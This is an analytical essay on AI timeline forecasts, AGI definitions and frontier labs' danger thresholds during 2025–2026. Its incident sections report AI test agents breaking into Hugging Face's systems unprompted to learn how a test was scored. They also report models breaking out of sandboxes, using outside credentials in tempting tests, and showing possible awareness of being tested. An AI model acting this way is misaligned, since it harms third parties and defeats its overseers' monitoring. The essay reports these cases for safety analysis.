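The figure of 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labor 122 years away.

Taken literally, the definitions imply the opposite order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions", which is fair on this point.

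The wording of the questions is a likely cause of the gap, since it can't be explained by a real difference in breadth or by the respondents, who came from the same pool of published researchers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents in 2023 had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a late date. The word "task" may instead bring to mind something short and self-contained, like translating a page. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs like jury service where being human is an advantage, but some may have found those instructions hard to follow.

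Portfolio reports that the latest edition's researchers are unsure why the gap is so large, but think differences in the definitions and the questions may explain part of it.

The form of the question can also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers for the every-task and every-occupation definitions, which gives a 20 percent chance of human-level performance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. It also found that other people had reported the every-task dates far more often than the every-occupation dates, so readers who saw only the every-task dates would have missed how much the forecast depended on the question.

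The choice of definition affects the early dates less than the medians. In 2023, the forecast dates for a 10 percent chance were 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians. Someone deciding when to have safeguards ready should probably care more about the 10 percent dates.

Even the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey is a poor guide to expert opinion at the end of 2026. Its answers predate all the models of 2025 and 2026. Only about 10 percent of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample was drawn from.

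### Changing only the breadth

A cleaner comparison keeps the respondents and the subject the same and changes only how much work AI has to cover. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, did this with people attending three AI conferences in 2018. They asked about all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median answers were:

| Share of paid human tasks that AI could do | Time from 2018 | Year |
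|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | already possible | 2018 |
| 40% | 5 years | 2023 |
| 60% | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | 25 years | 2043 |
| 99% | 50 years | 2068 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the last two give dates for a 50 percent chance, while the others estimate the share that AI could do at a given time. But the 90 and 99 percent rows differ only in breadth, and those nine percentage points add 25 years. DeepMind's levels don't define "most". Based on these answers, a forecaster who took it to mean 60 percent would expect the milestone in 2028, while one who took it to mean 99 percent would expect it in 2068.

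The forecasts are old, so the shape of the curve is now more useful than its dates. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two larger conferences.

### A demanding definition and its wording

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. For the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost at most five times as much to run as a person.

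In DeepMind's terms, this is at least an Expert AGI, with "most" read strictly and a limit on cost added. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The definition is almost certainly part of the reason these dates are so late, because the same panel expected narrower progress much sooner. The median expert gave 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028, for when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

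That leaves about 20 years between a fairly deep skill in one field and great depth in almost every office job. Hacking depends on programming, so a forecaster worried about hacking would learn more from the first date than from the second. The programming skill may arrive even before the first date. The panel expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to take about three and a half hours, but while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

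The 2050 forecast also assumes that more than half of the institute's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked panellists how likely such agreement was, and then in what year it would come if it did. The median probability was 80 percent. Taken at face value, the answers give a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057. Some of the remaining doubt may be about the other panellists rather than the technology, since people could refuse to call a system AGI even if it met the definition.

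This kind of wording can easily mislead. An earlier report from the panel presented answers about what panellists would say as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The figure of 23 percent for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 is the share of panellists that the average expert thinks will choose that description, not the probability that the scenario will happen.

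A footnote in the institute's 2026 post gives a second definition of the milestone, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system at the 90th percentile would fall well short of that.

The forecasting website Metaculus hosts forecasts for two definitions that are closer together. Its "weakly general" system must hold a convincing conversation, do well on a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. Its "general" system must pass a harder conversation test, answer questions in many academic subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Many of the same people forecast both, so most of the four-year difference probably comes from the definitions.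 Some of it may come from robotics, because only the general system must do physical work.

Metaculus's later date comes 15 years or more before the institute's medians, even though Metaculus's definition requires a system to handle physical objects and the institute's does not. The institute's much higher standard of professional skill and the choice of forecasters are both likely reasons, but the two sets of answers are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

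### Who gives the forecast

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, shows more directly how forecasts depend on who is asked, because it put the same questions to the public and to the company's staff. It found that 39 percent of US adults and 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with over half of the staff.

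In the survey, the share of respondents who expected a Nobel-level discovery differed by 52 percentage points between the two groups. The public's figure was 34 points lower when the milestone was doing most of an ordinary job instead of making one great discovery. Both groups found it easier to imagine a machine with extraordinary ability in one area than one that could do most of what they did every day. This may be partly because people know the awkward parts of their own jobs much better than they know how scientists make discoveries.

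Staff have seen more of the technology, but they also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial interest in its success. Their confidence is some evidence about both the speed of progress and the kind of people who take such jobs.

Milestones also separate answers within a group of experts. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results for three milestones:

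| Milestone | Already exists | Expected within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best experts in a wide range of fields | 5.9% | not reported |
| AI that speeds up its own research and development with little human help | 26.2% | 21.4% |

Another 19.4 percent expected AGI in three to five years, so the median forecast falls in that range. Superintelligence demands depth, which explains why far fewer researchers thought it had arrived. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent thought superintelligence would take a technical breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI.

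Among the 103 researchers who responded, four more said that self-improving AI existed than said AGI did. In a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that at least some of them think a system can automate AI research before it is generally intelligent. One well-known forecasting model starts from that possibility.

### Automated coding as the first domino

The AI Futures Project is a small research group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027, and goes on to destroy humanity. Its forecasts don't begin with AGI. They begin with a narrow ability and follow its effects through several milestones:

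1. Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
2. Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): AI can carry out all AI research and development.
3. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI can do all digital tasks at least as well as the best human experts.
4. Superintelligence: AI is far better than the best people at those tasks.

The AI Futures Project estimates the date of the first milestone from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. The forecasters choose a task length they think would be enough for an automated coder. They then estimate how much "effective compute", which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms, a model would need to complete tasks of that length. Finally, they project when effective compute will reach that level.

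After that point, the model has a feedback loop. AI programmers speed up research, which produces better algorithms and more capable AI, which speeds up research again. Breadth comes last, because a system that can do all AI research can presumably work out how to train for the abilities it still lacks.

In this model, almost all the uncertainty about the three dangerous abilities comes from one earlier event, the arrival of automated coding. Suppose automated coding has a 30 percent chance of arriving within four years, the three abilities always follow within a year, and none can arrive without it. The chance of danger within five years is then about 30 percent, whether the danger requires one ability or all three. The model would therefore justify the first row of the table even if hacking, biology and persuasion have little in common as skills.

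Such a loop makes dates very uncertain. If capability doubles every 12 months, ten doublings take ten years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, they take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, which stays under 24 months however many doublings there are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of process hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. It adds that frictions in real systems usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows when they would slow automated AI research. A small error in estimating the first few steps could therefore move the forecast date of superintelligence by years.

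The project's dates have moved back and forth. HotNews.ro reported that by the start of 2026 the project's forecasters expected fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was then late 2029. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had moved it to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount. The project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. The definition of the automated coder did not change, so the shift of more than a year came from new evidence and new judgements about it.

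A larger shift followed on November 5, 2026, when METR published a report on progress inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Kokotajlo responded that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

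In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagrees with the project and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though "not so far under". His disagreement implies that the project now puts the chance at 50 percent or higher. He would still be surprised if nothing close to that milestone arrived by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow development. He also argues that forecasters should have reacted earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

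The METR report is serious evidence for the first part of the loop. If the pace has doubled and stays there, four years of work will take two. But outsiders can't check the most important data, because Anthropic removed them from the published report as trade secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

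The part of the model that matters most for breadth is the least tested. Toner's argument suggests that AI will improve fastest on well-specified tests, because a computer can check the answers. Faster progress on those tests doesn't show that an automated researcher would soon master negotiation, laboratory work or military planning. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter gave an earlier date than Lifland for the automated coder but a later one for TED-AI. Those dates imply a longer period than Lifland's in which AI is superb at programming but still weak elsewhere. A date for AGI would be least useful for predicting the danger from hacking during that period.

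### DeepMind's dates for different levels

Google DeepMind researchers share a set of AGI levels, but their forecasts use different milestones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues prepare for Exceptional AGI, the level that starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They consider it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030.

Shane Legg gives separate forecasts for a lower and a higher standard of AGI. He puts even odds on "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, arriving by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which could also match the greatest human achievements in science and the arts, to take some years longer.

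These forecasts are compatible even though Exceptional AGI is much more demanding than minimal AGI. Legg's 2028 date for minimal AGI is a median, while calling Exceptional AGI "plausible" by 2030 could mean a 10 or 20 percent chance. A safety team has good reason to plan for the early end of the range, because safeguards are worth much less if they arrive late. Quoting 2030 as the year in which DeepMind expects Exceptional AGI would therefore be a mistake.

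Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, give no date for any level. They use AGI to mean Competent AGI, roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their standard for superintelligence is far higher than that of DeepMind's original 2023 scheme, which required a system to outperform every individual human. Under the new standard, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

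Two people who both predict "ASI by 2035" could be making very different claims. *From AGI to ASI* has no name for a system as good as a human expert at everything, which would fall between its definitions of AGI and ASI. A million copies of such a system could change the world a great deal before anyone using the paper's terms would say ASI had arrived.

Genewein and colleagues give growth rates instead of dates. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 1,000. How much this would increase capability is much less certain. Capability could grow steadily, exponentially or somewhere in between, so they recommend using several forecasting models and revising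 them often. They warn that with growth this fast, a median date may be of very little use to decision-makers.

They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. To reach the median on most tasks, a system must master some of the harder ones, and by then it will have been far above the median on the easier ones for some time. A forecast of 2028 for Competent AGI therefore implies that many separate abilities will pass the human level before 2028, but it doesn't specify which ones or how long before.

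## When separate danger thresholds were reached, 2025 and 2026

The companies that build the most capable models have each published a policy that sets danger thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability in one domain, such as biology or hacking, that calls for extra safeguards, and the companies add these without waiting for AGI. Their decisions about which models have reached which thresholds give a record of when dangerous abilities appeared, though the companies set the thresholds and judge the results themselves.

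### Rules for one domain at a time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do all the work without people. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

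Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), another for novel ones (CB-2), and another for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for domains including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Under all three policies, a model can reach one threshold without reaching any other, and none of the policies has a threshold for breadth itself.

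The tests behind these thresholds measure depth, often by comparing models with specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, describes a test of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. On this test, 36 virologists averaged 22 percent, and OpenAI set its guide threshold at 31 percent, about the 80th percentile of those experts. Astra scored 56 percent, or 63 percent if its refusals count as correct answers.

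### The European Union's two tests

The EU AI Act applies a test of breadth, then one of depth. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities carries "systemic risk", and Article 55 then requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

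Regulators use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for both generality and performance. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

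| Invented model | Significant generality? | High-impact capabilities? | Duties as a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest chatbot | yes | no | documentation and copyright rules |
| Leading chatbot | yes | yes | the same, plus those for systemic risk |
| Dangerous model that only designs proteins | no | the question never arises | none |

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model can't meet the definition, however dangerous it is. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is ten times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but ESM3 generates proteins, not language or pictures. No one has shown that ESM3 is dangerous, but the definition could also exclude a dangerous successor. Article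 2(6) also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research.

The gap is slightly narrower than it looks, because a provider might dispute what counts as generality. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on a large amount of data in a particular way, should count as significantly general. A large biology model could fit that description. But the recital is only a guide to interpretation, and the later guidelines suggest that such a model would not count as general.

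Once a model has passed both tests, the European Commission's voluntary code of practice also calls for its provider to assess risks in separate domains, particularly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A narrow biology program could be reviewed indirectly if a general model used it as a tool, because the general model's provider would have to consider what the two can do together.

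### A dated record

The table lists the main decisions from the developers' own documents. "As a precaution" means the company applied safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, without claiming to have demonstrated it.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution |
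| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution; below High in AI self-improvement |
| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | reached CB-1 (known weapons) but not CB-2 (novel ones); below the AI research threshold |
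| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | not at CB-2; below the AI research threshold, with stated uncertainty |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic's expected future models | AI research threshold met |

Only the Critical rating rests mainly on demonstrated ability. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had enough evidence to assign the rating. Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving advice. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

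Outside testers found less, according to the security company Irregular's results. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who interpreted "many" well-protected systems more strictly might have waited for a later model before declaring the threshold reached, but OpenAI was right not to wait, given the harm a late declaration could do.

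Anthropic also defines its top cyber tier differently. According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company requires a model to run cyber operations completely on its own, develop new attack capabilities and persist as conditions change, and it does not think Mythos 5.2 has reached that tier. Because the two companies use different definitions and tests, their decisions don't show which model is more dangerous, though Astra may be the stronger attacker.

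A company can also change a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. Two models with the same ability may receive different ratings if one was assessed before a change and the other after it.

### A threshold is not a measured harm

Astra's High rating in biology depends on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra passed three when refusals were counted as correct, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI also says studies in real laboratories could eventually change its conclusion.

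In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with ordinary internet access only. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

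So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The language-model group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a benefit that would matter if thousands of people tried.

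The trial took place in the summer of 2025, just as OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. That precaution is compatible with the trial's result, because a precaution taken under uncertainty can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. But OpenAI did not claim, and the trial did not show, that AI began helping novices build biological weapons in July 2025. The trial's result also may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

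The trial also concerned novices, but scientists could pose a risk too. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). These were reported attempts, and the statement doesn't establish how much Claude would have helped.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is closer to that case, because it concerns helping people with some expertise make novel weapons. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, teams of experts worked on harmless stand-ins for such problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which details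 mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't specified what result would have changed its mind.

### The AI research thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic reached different positions on AI research in 2026. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real faults from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, below the guide threshold for High.

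In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and found no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's report on the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November with a different finding. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

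Whether this crossed Anthropic's threshold depends on AI's share of the acceleration, which METR put at more than half. If the share was 60 percent, AI accounted for 0.54 of the extra 0.9 and alone would have raised the pace to 1.54 times its earlier level, well short of double. At the top of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.08, just over double.

In its November 9 card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks that conclusion was wrong, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also read the threshold as already crossed. The card's estimate of the pace was 1.88 times the earlier rate, and 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. Mowshowitz and Cotra are right that the figures don't rule out a doubling, but most of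 the estimates are below 2 even before removing the part of the speedup that AI did not cause.

A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, both documents can be true, since the card was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading. The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration, and the company based its decision on the models it expected to build next. It also gave a good reason in the filing for acting on expectations, which was that it had sometimes noticed only afterwards that its work had sped up.

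Unlike the thresholds for hacking and biology, this one applies to the pace of a whole company, including its staff and computers, and no single model has to cross it. Anthropic told METR that Mythos 5.2 could solve most of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research.

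Anthropic has since postponed the first main stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. He wanted time to protect the models better against theft and to raise the company's standards for aligning them, and said the delay could be extended.

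### The Hugging Face incident

Danger thresholds describe what a model can do, and a model may do harm without reaching the highest one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No one had told the agents to attack the company. According to METR's investigation in August, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored.

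OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the break-in, and it had rated its earlier models High, not Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) treats the break-in and Astra's rating as separate developments. A serious attack by AI agents thus came before the first model to receive OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical.

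The incident bears on the claim by Morris and colleagues that harm from all narrow systems, and from general ones below Expert AGI, will come mainly from how people use them. The agents have no official rating, and their level depends on how many tasks count as "most". If they were about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, they probably matched or exceeded many professionals in programming and mathematics, but that model had done badly at learning the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

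| How strictly to read "most" | Plausible rating | What the incident implies |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all tasks, including learning new skills | Emerging or Competent AGI | a counterexample, since the agents chose a harmful act that no person had ordered |
| a bare majority of tasks | perhaps Expert AGI | outside the claim, but a system pursued the wrong goal one level before DeepMind expected such risks to be most serious |

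Someone could also rate the agents as narrow hacking systems, since hacking was the task. The incident would still be a counterexample, because the claim covers every narrow system.

Apparently nobody intended the break-in, but a defender of the claim could still reply that people caused it. OpenAI's staff gave the agents a hacking test, relied on barriers that failed, and ran the test without the protections used in its products, which the company believes would have prevented the break-in. Morris and colleagues also include accidents among the things people do with AI. But people build and run every AI system, so if any setup mistake counts as the source of the harm, no incident could count against the claim. Whether anyone intended the harmful act is a more useful test.

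One incident doesn't refute a claim about where *most* harm comes from, and criminals' use of AI may still cause more harm than accidents of this kind. But the incident weakens any plan that leaves the problem of uncontrolled AI until systems reach Exceptional AGI. Incidents in cyber tests similarly made Anthropic less certain about the risk from misalignment, so it raised its assessment from "very low" in July, in its card for Claude Opus 5, to "low" by September 1.

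The incident also depended on behaviour that neither a ladder nor a grid records. OpenAI later built simulated tests in which a model could attack the security systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did, although Astra is much better at hacking. Anthropic's models showed a similar change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 39 percent of scenarios designed to tempt it, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

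These improvements are encouraging but hard to interpret. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of most earlier Claude models, so the model might behave differently outside tests. OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable, and found that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour.

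### Domain by domain, or breadth first

The dates in the table seem to support a grid. At OpenAI, 14 months passed between the first High rating in biology and the Critical rating in cybersecurity, and Astra was still below High in AI research at that point. On this reading, giving a single date for AGI would have hidden all of these events.

The dates alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the thresholds are not equally demanding. If OpenAI had required more of a model before calling it High in biology, hacking might have come first. Changes from one model to the next are more informative, since the tests stay the same while the model improves:

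| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble well (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
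| Reproducing published biological AI models | 69% | 83% |

Between these two models, hacking improved greatly while several biology scores hardly moved. That would be hard to explain with a single general ability that raises everything at once. The cyber trend had jumped similarly earlier in the year.

The last row gives some support to the other reading, that broad models gained dangerous depth because they were broad. Reproducing a biological AI model mostly involves programming and running experiments on a computer, so skills that help with hacking help there too. Every model in the dated record is also general, rather than built only to hack or only to design viruses. The 29-hour attack on the browser required reading, planning and programming as well as knowledge of security flaws.

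But the companies' policies cover their own leading models, which are nearly all general, so their records could hardly show a narrow system reaching a threshold first. Some narrow programs are also still better at certain biology tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to design DNA sequences that particular proteins would bind to, and compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free program made for the purpose. Astra's designs were better only 11 percent of the time. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because other AI models judge the designs and no one checks them in a laboratory. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that general models will overtake specialized programs in every dangerous field at once.

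Developers can also influence the order in which models reach danger thresholds. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model, released in July, was close to Anthropic's best on many practical tasks but weaker at hacking and biological threats, partly because the company had avoided relevant training. A model can therefore have broad abilities without dangerous skill in specific fields. On September 1, Mythos 5.1 was still well ahead of Opus 5 in almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, but three weeks later Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 in every one that the company reported.

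The domain-by-domain reading better fits the evidence on what each model could do. The breadth-first reading better explains why one line of general models kept reaching thresholds in unrelated fields, and it gives reason to expect short gaps between fields. Anthropic's latest release reflects both readings. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, blocks high-risk hacking requests and most biology research. A less capable Claude model answers those requests, and the full model handles everything else.
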